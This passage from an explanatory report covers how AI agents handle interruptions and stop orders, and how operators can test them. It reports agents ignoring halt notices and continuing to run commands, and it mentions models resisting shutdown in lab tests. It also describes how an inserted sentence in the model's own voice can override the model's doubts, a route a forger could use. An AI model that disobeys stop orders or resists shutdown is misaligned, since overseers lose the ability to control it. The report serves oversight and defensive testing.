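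Changing the problem late in the reasoning reduced performance by up to 60%. The models often treated the update as suspect and kept working on the original problem. When the researchers added a sentence, in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified the update, the loss disappeared on the easier mathematics problems, but harder problems remained difficult. With that sentence, continuing from the interruption usually took less reasoning in total than starting again.

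Most of the models in these experiments had weights that anyone can download, because companies that keep their weights private don't let outsiders intervene in the middle of a model's reasoning. The models had no tools and changed nothing in the outside world, so the results are better evidence of what is lost when a model is interrupted than of whether stopping it is safe.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to real work. They gave six models 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop and a map service, and sent new instructions 60% of the way through. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, met the final goal within 10 further actions in about half the tasks. Allowing 30 actions raised this only to about 55%.

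Interrupted runs took about as many actions as uninterrupted ones, but the models generated more text. On average, Opus 4.5 produced 8% more tokens, Sonnet 4.5 22% more and Haiku 4.5 44% more. For most of the models, the increase was larger than average in tasks they failed both with and without the new instruction. A reserve based on the average interruption would therefore tend to be too small for runs where the agent is already doing badly.

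These were 2025 models, and newer ones may adapt better. The users in this experiment also wanted the agents to continue the task, not to stop it or undo their work.

### Tell incapacity from refusal

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey an order to stop. An agent was checking the health of a server when it received a notice to halt. Two older OpenAI models kept working in all 40 trials, running about two and a half more commands on average. They never mentioned the notice when it was part of a command's output, but always acknowledged it when it was a message in the conversation. In the same test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

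The task was small and stopping it required no resources, so a shortage can't explain these results. Munirathinam also tried a program outside the model that ended the run when the notice appeared. It worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% when the model decided whether to stop. But ending the agent's run doesn't stop copying jobs on other machines. Munirathinam counted an agent as stopped only if it ran no further commands. That is a fair test for a health check, but the migration agent would fail it by closing its jobs properly.

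Some models have also resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, so an operator whose drill fails needs to know whether the agent was unable to obey or unwilling. One way to find out is to run the same rollback three times on fresh copies. The agent first gets its normal reserve, then much more money and time than it should need. A prepared script then does the work with the normal reserve and no AI model. If the agent fails with its normal reserve, the other two results help to explain why:

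| Agent with ample reserve | Script with normal reserve | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The reserve is too small |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent's calls to its model use up the difference |
| Fails | Fails | Something that money cannot replace is missing, such as a password or a saved copy |
| Fails | Succeeds | The agent missed the order, does not know how to carry it out, or refuses |

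To separate the explanations in the last row, the operator can check the log for any sign that the agent noticed the order, then give it the same restoration as an ordinary task, with no migration to abandon. If the agent restores the records when that is its task, but keeps copying when the order interrupts it, it is probably able but unwilling to carry out the order. *UndoBench* similarly separates competence at a task from the ability to recover, because an agent that can't do the task reveals little about its recovery.

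If the agent reports that it ran out of money, the operator should compare that with the budget program's records. If the agent had actually refused the order, reserving more money would not prevent the same problem from happening again. An operator who mistook a shortage for a refusal might retrain or replace an agent that was only $49 short.

### Forged orders

A stop that works for the overseer may also work for an impostor. Perez writes that a stop can fail because nobody uses it when they should, or because somebody uses it without good cause. For the migration, a forged stop order wastes $10 and 15 minutes. A forged rollback order is worse, because it reverses up to 40 good batches and spends the $80 the company may need for a real fault.

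Drills should include some false stop and rollback orders, for example from an account that copies the overseer's name or in a message that the agent passes on. The budget program should refuse them and alert the overseer. The operator should count how many false orders the program accepts and how many real ones it rejects, since a stricter check might block a real order from the overseer's deputy at night.

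The program, not the model, has to make this check. Wu and colleagues overcame their models' doubts by adding a sentence saying the update was genuine, and a forger who can add text to the model's input could do the same.
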